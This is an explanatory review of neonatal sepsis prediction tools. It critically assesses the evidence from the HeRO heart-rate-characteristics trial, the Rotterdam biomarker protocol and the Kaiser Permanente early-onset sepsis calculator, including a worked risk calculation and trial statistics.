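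Both exchange rates are invented, but doctors' current practice supports the same conclusion. About 15% of the babies they evaluate for sepsis have a positive culture, which is more than three times the risk at an HRC index of 7. That 15% is an average, and doctors surely evaluate some babies at much lower risk. Still, a high score seems to justify treatment only when there is other evidence, such as a visible sign or another test.

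Hicks and Fairchild, who worked in the Virginia unit, say that no particular score should lead to antibiotics in every baby. They say a rise of one or two points above a baby's earlier level should at least lead clinicians to watch the baby very closely and consider antibiotics. They recommend examining the baby, asking the nurse or mother whether anything has changed, and checking the past week's scores for earlier rises unrelated to infection before deciding whether to wait, order tests or start treatment.

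Their example is a two-week-old girl, born at 30 weeks, who looked well but had an unstable temperature. Her HRC index had risen from 1 to 2.5 in six hours. Staff took cultures and started antibiotics, and the cultures grew *Klebsiella*, a Gram-negative bacterium. An index of 2.5 means a risk of only about 1.6%, and many premature babies have unstable temperatures, so neither sign alone was strong evidence of infection. This one success doesn't show how often babies with both signs turn out not to be infected.

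### Showing a trend or sounding an alert

The monitor in the HeRO trial showed the current score and a graph of the past five days. Moorman and colleagues told staff that a rising score should prompt them to examine the baby and consider blood tests, but they required no particular action and did not define how large a rise had to be. They argue that clinicians can readily understand the score, a multiple of the average risk, without a cut-off. They also wanted to test the score as hospitals would use it, as one more piece of information about a complicated patient.

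Moorman adds that risk rises smoothly with the score. An alert set at 3 would flag a baby with a score of 3.1 but not one with a score of 2.9, although their risks are 1.9% and 1.8%.

A single score also doesn't show what caused it or how it has changed. Two babies might both have a score of 3, one because of the drops used to widen the pupils for an eye examination and the other because of early sepsis. Or suppose a baby with chronic lung disease has a steady score of 3.5, while another baby's score climbs from 0.5 to 2.8 overnight. An alert set at 3 would sound all week for the first baby but not for the second, even though the second baby's graph is more worrying.

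A hospital could instead set an alert for a rise above the baby's own baseline. That would deal with the steady score of 3.5, but someone then has to define the baseline. If it is the average of the past few days, a slow deterioration will also raise the baseline and may never trigger the alert.

Kausch and colleagues point out that a display without alerts avoids alarm fatigue but relies on staff to check and interpret the scores unprompted. That is a lot to ask of a nurse with several sick babies, and it is hard to tell whether anyone saw a score rise. With a fixed threshold, the hospital can specify a response, such as an examination within the hour, and check afterwards whether it happened.

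Alerts can work in some settings. Moorman, who generally argues against them, credits a Kaiser Permanente system for adult patients with reducing deaths at 19 hospitals. That system included well-informed intermediaries, so its success does not show that alerts sent straight to a busy ward would also reduce deaths. The HeRO trial does not show whether alerts help newborns, because it compared a visible score with a hidden one and had no group with alerts.

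### Adding a blood test before treatment

A hospital can also use a high score to trigger a quick blood test, and base the decision to treat on the result. Bury and colleagues propose a two-step approach of this kind, using a sensitive index to raise suspicion early and a more specific one to confirm the infection.

Suppose 1,000 babies have an HRC index of 4, so about 25 are about to be diagnosed with sepsis. A blood test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity (invented figures) would be positive in 20 of those 25 and in 195 of the other 975. About one positive result in 11 would be correct, compared with one high score in 40. However, this would require taking 1,000 blood samples, and five babies with sepsis would have falsely reassuring results.

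The real gain could be smaller because this calculation assumes that the score and the blood test make unrelated mistakes, and inflammation without infection can affect both. Cao and colleagues' two-step system in Philadelphia had the same weakness.

The Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam has tried this approach. Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening*, describe a guideline that it introduced in January 2018 for preterm babies more than 72 hours old. When the HRC index rises more than two points above a baby's baseline, clinicians can consider measuring three substances in the blood that increase with inflammation:

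- interleukin-6, with a cut-off of 100 pg/mL
- procalcitonin, with a cut-off that depends on the baby's maturity and age
- C-reactive protein, with a cut-off of 20 mg/L

The hospital tests three markers because they rise at different stages of the body's response to infection. Results usually arrive within 90 minutes. If the markers are raised, staff take a blood culture and start antibiotics. A baby with clear signs of sepsis gets antibiotics immediately, whatever the score.

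The researchers compared 515 babies born before 32 weeks and admitted in the two years before the change with 620 admitted in the two and a half years after it. Doctors took blood cultures for suspected sepsis 377 times in the first period and 434 times in the second. The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for sex and gestational age.

| | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, any cause | 12.0% | 11.3% | P = 0.70 |
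| Death within 10 days, per suspected episode | 10.3% | 7.6% | Odds ratio 0.69 (0.42 to 1.12) |
| Needed a breathing tube, per episode | 26.0% | 21.0% | Odds ratio 0.71 (0.48 to 1.04) |
| Very low platelet count, per episode | 13.8% | 8.5% | Odds ratio 0.57 (0.36 to 0.90) |
| Blood cultures per baby (median) | 2 | 2 | P = 0.84 |
| Blood tests for inflammation per baby (median) | 1 | 3 | P < 0.001 |
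| Antibiotic days per baby (median) | 6 | 6 | P = 0.91 |
| Antibiotic days per 1,000 hospital days (median) | 178.6 | 168.1 | P = 0.06 |

The fall in deaths within 10 days could easily be due to chance. The need for drugs to support the heart and circulation barely changed (odds ratio 0.94). But babies with sepsis were less ill in the second period, according to a score that combines breathing, circulation and platelet count (P = 0.01). Their scores were lower both before doctors suspected sepsis and during the illness.

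Kurul and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors were detecting sepsis earlier. They may be right, but earlier detection can make babies look healthier without helping them. The researchers measured severity from 24 hours before each blood culture to 48 hours after it. If doctors took the culture earlier in the illness, the baby would look less ill at each of those times, even if the illness ran the same course. Starting the count earlier also pushes some deaths past the tenth day. Counting all deaths in hospital, whatever the cause, avoids this problem. That number hardly changed, but it includes many deaths that no sepsis monitor could prevent.

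Other changes in care could also explain some of the difference, because the study had no comparison group treated at the same time. In January 2020 the hospital began giving pentoxifylline, a drug that dampens inflammation, to babies with suspected sepsis and very high interleukin-6 or C-reactive protein. Leaving out the last six months of the study, when the drug was in use, made little difference to the results. Adjusting for wider trends in treatment slightly weakened the apparent effect on deaths. The study also has no interleukin-6 or procalcitonin results from the first period, so any benefit could have come from the extra tests rather than the heart rate score.

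The Rotterdam guideline was meant to prevent the extra cultures and antibiotics that a score might cause. In the HeRO trial, babies whose scores were visible had 10% more blood cultures. There was no such increase in Rotterdam, and antibiotic use fell slightly if it changed at all. But doctors did not become noticeably better at choosing which babies to culture. The share of suspected episodes that turned out not to be sepsis was 39% in the first period and 40% in the second.

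The downside for the babies was more blood tests. Kurul and colleagues suggest that staff could avoid some tests by learning to recognise rises in the score that have other causes. To find out whether the protocol itself helps, they propose a randomised trial, or a study in which several units introduce the monitor at different times.

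## Testing whether showing the score saves lives

A score can predict sepsis well without helping any babies, because staff may ignore it or already suspect the infection. It could even do harm by prompting unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. The direct way to find out is to show the score for some babies, hide it for others and compare their outcomes. Moorman and colleagues did this with the HRC index in the HeRO trial, which ran in nine American units from April 2004 to May 2010.

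### What the trial compared

The researchers randomly split 3,003 very low birth weight babies in half, at an average age of 3.8 days. The software calculated the score for every baby, but displayed it on a separate screen for one group and stored it where staff couldn't see it for the other. All the babies also had ordinary bedside monitors. Staff could respond to the score as they saw fit, so the trial tested the combined effect of displaying it and whatever they did in response.

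The analysis excluded 14 babies, mostly because they turned out to be ineligible or their parents withdrew consent. That left 1,500 with displayed scores and 1,489 with hidden ones. The two groups were very similar at the start, with average birth weights of 999 g and 986 g.

The main outcome was the number of days, out of the 120 after random assignment, on which a baby was alive and not on a ventilator. A baby who survived after 20 days on a ventilator would count as 100, and one who died after 30 days on a ventilator would count as 0. This outcome reflects the researchers' original expectation, recorded in the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of Heart Rate Characteristics Monitoring in Neonates*, that the score would reduce the number of babies who needed a ventilator because of sepsis or a similar illness.

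| | Score displayed | Score hidden | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator (mean) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Deaths | 122 (8.1%) | 152 (10.2%) | 0.04 |
| Days on a ventilator (mean) | 12.9 | 13.0 | 0.91 |
| Days in the unit (mean) | 59.6 | 58.7 | 0.47 |
| Days on antibiotics (mean) | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |
| Blood cultures for suspected sepsis, per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if displaying the score had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. By that standard, the difference in the trial's main outcome was not significant, but the reduction in deaths, one of four secondary outcomes, was.

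### Why the main outcome missed

Time on a ventilator was almost identical in the two groups, so nearly all of the 2.3-day difference in the main outcome came from babies who lived longer. The main outcome and the deaths are therefore not separate pieces of evidence. The hoped-for drop in the number of babies needing ventilation seems not to have happened, although total ventilator days are only a rough measure of that.

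The trial was also much too small for its main outcome. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 2.0 days. With 3,000 babies, that required a standard deviation of about 17 days, but the actual figure was between 35 and 38. With that much variation, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true two-day difference, and even the larger difference they observed was not statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the display does nothing.

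### How firm the fall in deaths is

Babies whose scores were displayed died at about 78% of the rate of the others at any given point in their stay (hazard ratio 0.78, confidence interval 0.61 to 0.99). The researchers calculate that monitoring 48 babies prevents one death.

The figure of 48 is very uncertain. In a systematic review, *Heart Rate Characteristics Monitoring for Late-Onset Sepsis in Preterm Infants*, Koppens, Onland and colleagues (2023) estimated the reduction in deaths at 2.1 percentage points, with an interval from 0.01 to 4.14. To prevent one death, a hospital would have to monitor 24 babies at the favourable end of that interval and about 10,000 at the other. One more death among the 1,500 babies whose scores were displayed would have extended the interval past zero. The researchers excluded 14 babies from the analysis, 11 of them from the displayed group. They did this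 before they saw the results, so there is no reason to suspect manipulation, but even a few exclusions could matter when the margin is this thin.

The number of outcomes is another reason for caution. The trial had one main and four secondary outcomes, and only one of the five, death, had a P value below 0.05. If the display had no effect and the five outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one such result would be 23%. The outcomes are related, so the true chance is lower, but a strict correction for five tests would require a P value below 0.01. However, death was part of the main outcome and matters more than anything else the researchers measured, so it is unlikely to have been picked out by searching the data.

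The trial also ran to its planned size, so its result doesn't come from stopping early when the difference happened to look large. A safety board received an analysis after every 300 completed patients, and the difference in deaths approached significance but never crossed the board's threshold for stopping. No unit had higher mortality among the babies whose scores were displayed.

The display probably reduces deaths, but by less than the 22% found in the HeRO trial. Results that only just reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, because a trial of the same size that happened to observe a smaller effect would not have reached significance. Even if the true reduction were 22%, an identical trial would have only about an even chance of reaching significance.

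### Larger and smaller babies

Most of the deaths were among babies under 1,000 g. In that group, 17.6% died with the score hidden and 13.2% with it displayed, a difference of one death for every 23 babies (hazard ratio 0.74, interval 0.57 to 0.95). Among heavier babies, 19 died with the score hidden and 22 with it displayed (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.60 to 2.06).

The researchers found no significant difference in the score's effect between the two weight groups (P = 0.22), so the trial doesn't show that only the smallest babies benefit. Only 41 of the heavier babies died, too few to rule out a large benefit for them, no benefit, or a doubling of their death rate. The case for monitoring is still stronger for the smallest babies, because more of them die and the same proportional reduction would save more lives.

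### Deaths after sepsis

If the score works by revealing infections earlier, deaths should fall mainly among babies with sepsis, and they did. Moorman and colleagues counted deaths in the 30 days after a baby's first episode of proven sepsis. Among these babies, 61 of 379 (16.1%) died when scores were hidden, compared with 36 of 358 (10.0%) when scores were displayed (P = 0.01).

Comparing death rates only among infected babies can be misleading, because staff who could see the score took more cultures. The extra cultures could have detected mild infections that would otherwise have been missed, lowering the death rate among infected babies even if displaying the score saved no lives. That doesn't seem to have happened, since proven sepsis was slightly less common in the group whose scores were displayed.

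It is safer to count deaths in the full randomised groups, regardless of how many babies had sepsis. The group whose scores were displayed had 30 fewer deaths overall, including 25 fewer within 30 days of proven sepsis. Deaths from all other circumstances were similar, at 86 in the displayed group and 91 in the control group. Earlier diagnosis could have pushed a few deaths past the 30-day cutoff, but moving the diagnosis by a day or so is unlikely to account for 25 of them. The concentration of the reduction among babies with sepsis is the trial's best evidence that it is real, because there is no particular reason to expect a chance difference to fall mainly in that group.

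A later analysis of the same babies also found lower mortality when the score was displayed. *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial* (Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues, 2013) reports 974 episodes of late-onset sepsis in 700 babies. Within 30 days, 19.6% of those with hidden scores had died, compared with 11.8% of those with displayed scores (relative risk 0.61, interval 0.43 to 0.87). Both percentages are higher than in the first report, perhaps because that report counted only deaths after a baby's first episode. The mix of bacteria was similar in both groups, so milder infections are unlikely to explain the lower mortality in the displayed group.

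Fairchild and colleagues also found that large, abrupt rises in the score before diagnosis were less common when staff could see the score. They suggest that doctors were diagnosing sepsis earlier in the illness, before the score had time to climb. But nobody can know when a premature baby's infection began, so the trial couldn't measure whether treatment started sooner.

The 22% reduction was in deaths from every cause among all the babies, but some later accounts mistakenly describe it as a fall in deaths from sepsis. Deaths after sepsis fell by about 40%, the figure that NIH's *Predictive informatics monitoring in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2024), a summary of a US government research grant to the Virginia group, gives for the trial. Both figures are correct, but the 40% applies to only about a quarter of the babies, and nobody could identify those babies when the trial began.

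### How a score that is usually wrong could save lives

Most high scores on the HRC index are false alarms, but the index can still save lives if a few of its warnings prevent deaths and the rest do little harm.

High scores could account for the trial's fall in deaths even if they rarely led staff to save a life. Deaths soon after proven sepsis fell by about 17 per 1,000 babies. Each baby contributed an average of 61 days in hospital, so 1,000 babies would contribute 61,000. If a tenth of scores are above 2, as in the developers' units, about 6,100 of those days would have a high score. Staff would then have had to save one life for every 360 or so days of high scores, and could have examined the baby and found nothing on the other 359.

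Those false alarms also seem to have led to only modest amounts of extra testing and treatment. On the trial's averages, each death prevented came with roughly 15 to 20 extra blood cultures and 34 extra days of antibiotics, spread over 48 babies. The increase in antibiotics could easily be due to chance, and some of it may have occurred because babies who survive have more days on which to receive them.

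The score's low sensitivity is harder to reconcile with the trial's result. At Vanderbilt, one of the trial hospitals, only 37% of babies with bloodstream infections had a recorded score of 2 or more in the two days beforehand. Yet in the trial, the death rate after proven sepsis fell by 38%. If only scores of 2 or more helped, and babies with and without them were equally likely to die, staff would have had to save every high-scoring infected baby who would otherwise have died, which isn't believable.

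At least one of those assumptions must be wrong, or the true benefit must be smaller. The sickest babies may have the highest scores, and Moorman reports that the course of the score over time separated septic babies into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. Staff may also have responded to a rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which a threshold of 2 would miss. The interval in Fairchild and colleagues' analysis also includes a reduction as small as 13%, which a score with poor sensitivity could plausibly achieve.

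### What else the screen might have done

The trial measured the effect of displaying the score, which could have saved lives in ways other than prompting earlier antibiotics. Moorman and colleagues suggest that the score may also have drawn attention to other infections or to necrotizing enterocolitis. The spikes in POWS that Kausch and colleagues reviewed often coincided with problems other than sepsis. But there were only five fewer deaths outside the 30 days after proven sepsis, so other illnesses probably account for a small part of the benefit.

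Low scores could have helped too. Moorman (2022) supposes that they reassured doctors and prevented about as many sepsis evaluations as high scores caused. Doctors took more cultures when scores were displayed, however. Moorman describes the increase as not significant, but its P value was 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The trial didn't record why doctors took each culture, so low scores could have reassured doctors even though the total rose.

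The extra screen may have helped by making staff look at those babies more often, whatever number it showed. The researchers could have tested this with a third group of babies whose screens showed a plausible but meaningless score, but an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve that. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the information in the score and how much came from being reminded to check on the baby.

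The same nurses and doctors cared for both groups and knew which babies had a displayed score. This could have distorted the result in either direction. A nurse who learned from the screens what early sepsis looks like might have recognised it sooner in babies with hidden scores, which would make the display look less useful than it is. Or a busy nurse might have spent more time with babies whose scores were rising and less with the others. Some of the difference between the groups would then come from worse care for babies with hidden scores, and a hospital that displayed every baby's score would gain less than the trial suggests.

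Assigning whole units to one approach or the other would avoid most of this mixing, but it would need many more units. At least staff can't record deaths differently depending on what they believe about the monitor, except perhaps when a death follows a decision to withdraw treatment.

### The manufacturer's part in the trial

Medical Predictive Science Corporation, which makes the HeRO monitor, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the trial. The company also supplied the monitors and the trial's database software. Hospital staff corrected a baby's records until six months after discharge. After that, the company corrected them when the hospital or the University of Virginia's trials office asked in writing.

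The trial report states that neither funder had any role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. But Reuters Health reported in 2011 that Moorman, the lead investigator, was the company's chief medical officer. The trial report also discloses that he and a colleague, Douglas Lake, held shares in the company and had consulting agreements with it.

The data on deaths were the hardest for this arrangement to affect. The university's trials office collected them directly from the units every week and verified each death in the medical record. Every correction to the database left an audit trail, and an independent statistician ran the analyses. The data on ventilator days and antibiotic days were easier to affect because they went through the company's software, but neither measure showed a benefit. The conflict of interest raises more concern about how people have interpreted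 and promoted the result than about the death count.

### Length of stay and later disability

Babies with displayed scores spent slightly longer in the unit on average. Fewer deaths could explain this, because a baby who dies in the second week has a short stay. In *Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristics Monitoring*, Swanson, King and colleagues (2018) went back to the trial data to look for a benefit among survivors. They found that 83.6% of babies with displayed scores went home alive before day 120, compared with 80.1% of the others (P = 0.014). More than half of that gap probably comes from the fall in deaths that the trial had already counted.

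Swanson and colleagues' other positive finding was that survivors with a positive blood or urine culture went home 3.2 days earlier, measured by postmenstrual age, when their scores were displayed (P = 0.026). This may underestimate the benefit, because any very sick babies the display saved would have had long stays. But they examined several measures in three overlapping groups of babies, years after the trial ended, and found no significant difference in the remaining measures, so the result needs confirmation.

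A more serious concern is that the monitor, by keeping the sickest babies alive, might increase the number who survive with severe brain damage. In *Mortality and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes in the Heart Rate Characteristics Monitoring Randomized Controlled Trial*, Schelonka, Carlo and colleagues (2020) followed babies born weighing 1,000 g or less until 18 to 22 months after their due date. They counted those who had died or had neurodevelopmental impairment, defined as moderate or severe cerebral palsy, very low scores for language or thinking, deafness in both ears or blindness in both eyes. Of the babies with hidden scores, 44.4% had died or were impaired, compared with 38.9% of those with displayed scores (relative risk 0.87, interval 0.73 to 1.05).

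That difference could be due to chance, and almost all of it came from deaths. Subtracting the deaths leaves 37 impaired children among about 207 survivors with hidden scores and 44 among about 241 with displayed scores, or 18% in both groups. The extra survivors therefore don't seem to have been more likely than other survivors to be impaired. But the researchers knew the combined outcome for only 628 of 884 babies, and the children who never came back for testing may have differed from those who did.

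The missing children also make deaths look more common in this study than they were, at 32.0% and 24.8%, because the researchers knew about the babies who had died but lost track of many survivors.

Moorman's 2022 article lists reduced "neurodevelopmental problems" among the trial's benefits. The evidence is that two further combined outcomes, death or severe cerebral palsy and death or a mildly low cognitive score, were less common when scores were displayed. Both outcomes include death, so the differences may only reflect the fall in deaths.

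### Has anyone repeated the trial?

Apparently nobody has repeated the HeRO trial. Koppens and colleagues searched four databases and found 15 papers on monitoring with the HRC index. The three that reported randomised results all drew on that trial. In May 2026, Kumar and colleagues still relied on it as evidence that a timely risk score can reduce deaths. They call it "the 2013 Fairchild trial", which could suggest a second experiment, but the 2013 paper reanalysed data from the same babies. The Rotterdam study was not randomised.

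A repeat trial would need about 8,000 very low birth weight babies to have a 90% chance of confirming a fall in deaths from 10.2% to 8.1%. The HeRO trial took six years to enrol 3,003. A trial limited to babies under 1,000 g might need only about 2,900, if the larger effect in that group is real. If the effect is smaller than the HeRO trial found, which seems likely, both trials would need more babies.

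Early enthusiasm may have made a repeat trial even harder, because doctors who believe that a monitor saves lives will be reluctant to hide its score for half of their patients. In 2011 Moorman told Reuters Health that the monitoring "should be standard of care". Judy Aschner, a co-author at Vanderbilt with no ties to the company, said it already was in Vanderbilt's 83-bed unit, where staff presented the score on morning rounds.

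Moorman has since written of the trial that "Unless repeated, there can be no gainsaying the result." An observational study from one hospital can't overturn a randomised trial. But the result needs to be repeated before anyone treats it as settled, because it comes from a single trial, its interval almost touches zero, and an officer of the manufacturer led the work.

The Virginia group's current NIH grant runs until April 2027. Its listed aims are to improve the prediction software, study differences between hospitals, and share data and methods. They don't include a new trial of whether showing a score saves lives, and no such trial has been done for POWS. *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis* describes the existing work as a foundation for a clinical trial of POWS and acknowledges that its effect on care, good or bad, is still unknown. The HeRO result can't be assumed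 to apply to POWS, because staff would be responding to different babies at different times.

### The Virginia pilot

The recent study *Integrated Predictive Monitoring for Sepsis and Necrotizing Enterocolitis* (NCT07254559) covers 144 very low birth weight babies at the University of Virginia. It is registered as observational and lists no intervention, although its official title includes the words "Pilot Randomized Clinical Trial".

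The title probably comes from the grant that paid for the work. NIH's *Integrated physiomarker, biomarker and clinical predictive analytics for early warning of sepsis* (2020) describes a plan by Brynne Sullivan, a neonatologist at Virginia, to combine monitor signals, blood markers of immune activity and clinical risk factors into one warning system. The plan's third and final aim was a small randomised trial to test whether such monitoring was feasible and to prepare for a larger trial at several hospitals.

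The actual study seems to have been more modest. The summary on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes it as a "behind the scenes pilot trial in the computer lab involving chart review", aimed at building models that predict the two diseases. Syfrah (2025), another website that reproduces registry data, lists it as a retrospective case-control study, in which researchers compared the records of babies who had become ill with those of babies who had not. The study ran from January to October 2024, and the team registered it in November 2025, a year after it ended.

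The team posted results in February 2026. The study's only primary outcome was the number of babies who developed sepsis or necrotizing enterocolitis, so the results can't show whether integrated monitoring changes what doctors do or how many babies survive. Answering that would require showing staff the combined score for some babies and hiding it for others, which seems to have been the original plan.

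## The early-onset sepsis calculator, which advises who can go without antibiotics

The HRC index and POWS are meant to make doctors suspect sepsis sooner, but Kaiser Permanente built its calculator because doctors were treating many babies born near term for an infection very few of them had. *A Quantitative, Risk-Based Approach to the Management of Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis* (Kuzniewicz, Puopolo and colleagues, 2017) reports that American guidelines led doctors to evaluate 15% to 20% of these babies for sepsis and give antibiotics to 5% to 8%, although fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these babies had a proven infection.

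Those guidelines sorted babies by category. If the mother had chorioamnionitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the fetus, the baby got antibiotics even if it looked well. The calculator instead estimates each baby's probability of sepsis.

### How the calculation works

The first step estimates the risk at birth from facts about the mother and the pregnancy. Kaiser Permanente's *FAQ for EMR Implementation* gives the formula for the original version, a logistic regression like those behind the HRC index and POWS:

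log-odds = intercept + 0.868 × temperature − 6.9325 × weeks + 0.0877 × weeks² + 1.2256 × (hours + 0.05)^0.2 + adjustments

The temperature is the mother's highest before the birth, in degrees Fahrenheit. "Weeks" is the length of the pregnancy and "hours" is the time since her waters broke. The adjustments cover antibiotics given in labour and whether she carries group B *Streptococcus*, a common bacterium that causes about half of early-onset cases. The intercept depends on the local incidence of early-onset sepsis, which the hospital enters.

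| Input | Effect on the odds of sepsis |
|---|---|
| Mother's temperature | Each extra 1°F multiplies them by 2.4 |
| Length of pregnancy | About six times higher at 35 weeks than at 39 |
| Time since waters broke | About four times higher at 12 hours than at zero |
| Group B *Streptococcus* | 1.8 times higher if the mother carries it |
| Antibiotics in labour | About a third as high if given in time |

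The second step uses the baby's condition. In *Stratification of Risk of Early-Onset Sepsis in Newborns ≥34 Weeks’ Gestation*, Escobar, Puopolo and colleagues (2014) compared 350 infected babies with 1,063 others, all drawn from 608,014 births. They sorted the babies into three groups. Babies who had a seizure or needed a ventilator, for example, were "clinically ill". Those with milder signs that persisted, such as fast breathing or a fast heart rate, were "equivocal". The rest were "well appearing".

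Each group has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that condition is among infected babies as among uninfected ones. Multiplying the odds of infection at birth by this ratio gives the odds after the examination. MSD Manuals' *Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis Risk Prediction* lists the recommended action for each level of risk.

| Risk per 1,000 births | Recommended action |
|---|---|
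| Below 1 both at birth and after the examination | Routine care |
| 1 or more at birth, below 1 after the examination | Check vital signs every 4 hours for 24 hours |
| 1 to 3 after the examination | Blood culture, and vital signs every 4 hours |
| 3 or more after the examination | Antibiotics |
| Below 3, but the baby is clinically ill | Strongly consider antibiotics |

At the threshold of 3 per 1,000, doctors would treat about 332 uninfected babies for each infected one. The same threshold on the HRC index would keep many very low birth weight babies on antibiotics permanently, because their average daily risk is about 6 per 1,000. The calculator can use such a low threshold because it guides one decision, made in the first day of life.

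### One baby, several answers

Suppose a baby is born at exactly 39 weeks, 12 hours after the waters broke. The mother's highest temperature was 100.4°F (38°C), she doesn't carry group B *Streptococcus*, and she had no antibiotics. The hospital enters an incidence of 0.5 per 1,000, for which the intercept is 40.5656:

log-odds = 40.5656 + 87.1472 − 270.3675 + 133.3917 + 2.0163 = −7.2467

That is a probability of 0.00071, or 0.71 per 1,000. The table shows how the risk and the advice change with the baby's condition, and what they would be if the hospital had entered 0.3 instead.

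| Baby's condition | Likelihood ratio | Incidence 0.3 | Incidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well appearing | 0.41 | 0.17, routine care | 0.29, routine care |
| Equivocal | 5.0 | 2.1, blood culture | 3.5, antibiotics |
| Clinically ill | 21.2 | 9.0, antibiotics | 14.9, antibiotics |

The examination has by far the largest effect on the estimated risk, changing it by a factor of about 50, while the choice of incidence changes it by a factor of less than two. But for a baby whose examination is equivocal, the choice of incidence determines whether the calculator recommends antibiotics.

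The developers' use of the upper end of the confidence interval for each likelihood ratio has the same effect, though it is less visible. They chose it to err towards treatment. Escobar and colleagues' best estimate of the ratio for an equivocal baby was 3.75, but the calculator uses 5.0. With 3.75, this baby's risk would be 2.7 and the calculator would advise a blood culture without antibiotics, even at an incidence of 0.5.

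### Before and after at Kaiser Permanente

Kuzniewicz and colleagues followed 204,485 babies born at 35 weeks or later in Kaiser's 14 northern Californian hospitals from 2010 to 2015. The hospitals introduced the calculator in two stages. From December 2012, doctors could look up the risk at birth but got no advice on what to do. From July 2014, the calculator also took the baby's condition into account and recommended an action.

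| | Before the calculator | Full calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Blood culture in the first 24 hours | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Antibiotics in the first 24 hours | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Antibiotics at 24 to 72 hours | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Days of antibiotics per 100 births | 16.0 | 8.5 |
| Readmissions with proven sepsis per 100,000 births | 5.2 | 5.3 |

After adjusting for earlier trends, the researchers estimated that early antibiotic use fell by 1.8 percentage points. They found no significant change during the first stage, when doctors had a number but no recommendation. Recommendations may therefore have mattered more than the number. But the second stage added the examination as well as the recommendations, so the study can't separate their effects.

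The evidence on safety rests on very few babies. Twelve babies born during the second stage had sepsis diagnosed from a culture taken before they first went home. Six were ill at birth and got antibiotics at once. Five looked well at birth and developed signs later in their stay, and one never developed any. Three more went home well and came back with a fever and a positive culture.

For two of the 12, the older guidelines would have led to earlier antibiotics. One, with an estimated risk of only 0.15 per 1,000, developed fast breathing, recovered and went home before the culture grew *E. coli*. The other had an estimated risk of 2.3 per 1,000, so staff took a culture at birth and started treatment when it grew group B *Streptococcus*. Repeat cultures taken before treatment were sterile in both, and the researchers suspect that the bacteria had been in the blood only briefly.

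None of the six babies who went without antibiotics at birth died or needed a ventilator. But even if waiting seriously harmed one such baby in five, a group of six would escape serious harm about a quarter of the time.

### The Dutch randomised trial

In *Safety and effectiveness of the early-onset sepsis calculator to reduce antibiotic exposure* (2025), Van der Weijden, Janssen and colleagues randomly assigned ten Dutch hospitals to use either the calculator or the national guideline, which counts risk factors. The trial included 1,830 babies born at 34 weeks or later with at least one risk factor. Because each hospital used only one method, doctors didn't have to switch between the two on the same ward.

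| | Calculator | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in the first 24 hours | 7.2% | 26.6% |
| At least one sign of harm | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Proven early-onset sepsis | 2 babies | 3 babies |
| Days of antibiotics per treated baby (median) | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The drop in antibiotic use is large, and total days of antibiotics also fell, despite the longer courses. Some of the difference is probably because more babies in the guideline hospitals had trouble breathing at the first examination (27.7%, compared with 12.9% in the calculator hospitals). Breathing trouble counts towards treatment under the guideline, so those hospitals would have treated more babies anyway.

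The same imbalance affects the measure of harm, which almost entirely counted babies who needed help with breathing. Adjusting for the imbalance moved the relative risk from 0.48 to 0.74 (interval 0.60 to 0.92), still within the trial's safety limit of 1.5. Van der Weijden and colleagues doubt that the calculator itself improved the babies' breathing, since it doesn't guide breathing support.

The trial can't show what happens when the calculator misses an infection. All five babies with proven sepsis got antibiotics right after birth, so no baby in the trial had a proven infection that went untreated because of a low score.

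### Results elsewhere

Most non-randomised studies in other hospitals have found that antibiotic use falls. AAFP's *Point-of-Care Guides*, a series for American family doctors, describes a meta-analysis of six such studies, with 172,385 babies in total, and all six found a significant reduction. Van der Weijden and colleagues cite a pooled reduction of about 44%. *Neonatal Early Onset Sepsis* (Pontello, Favero and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of babies given antibiotics in Treviso, Italy, fell from 3% to 1.4%.

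How much the calculator reduces antibiotic use depends on why doctors were treating babies. *Utility of the neonatal early onset sepsis calculator* describes a low-risk American population of 1,187 babies. Doctors had given antibiotics to 14.3% of them, and the calculator would have recommended or strongly suggested antibiotics for 13.8%. Most evaluations in this group were for breathing trouble, which also raises the calculator's estimate of sepsis risk.

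The developers revised the model in 2024 because the original used births from 1993 to 2007, before American hospitals routinely screened all pregnant women for group B *Streptococcus*. *Update to the Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis Calculator Utilizing a Contemporary Cohort* (2024) covers 412,595 births from 2010 to 2020. The new version had a sensitivity of 80%, compared with 76% for the old one, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). With the new version, 3.7% of babies would receive antibiotics instead of 3.5%. That is 158 more babies treated for each extra case found, fewer than the 332 uninfected babies per case allowed under the treatment threshold.

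### Infected babies with low scores

Those sensitivities come from the developers' own hospitals. Achten, Plötz and colleagues (2021), in *Stratification of Culture-Proven Early-Onset Sepsis Cases*, collected the records of 234 infected babies from 18 studies that were not used to build the calculator. They worked out what it would have recommended for each baby, using the same incidence of 0.6 per 1,000 for all of them.

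| Recommendation | At first assessment | By 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, or strongly consider them | 41% | 61% |
| More frequent checks, with or without a culture | 15% | 11% |
| Routine care | 44% | 28% |

Of the babies the calculator would have flagged for antibiotics at the first assessment, 84% were already clinically ill. A doctor would presumably have treated most of them without it. Achten and colleagues conclude that the calculator's method is close to one that relies on examining the baby.

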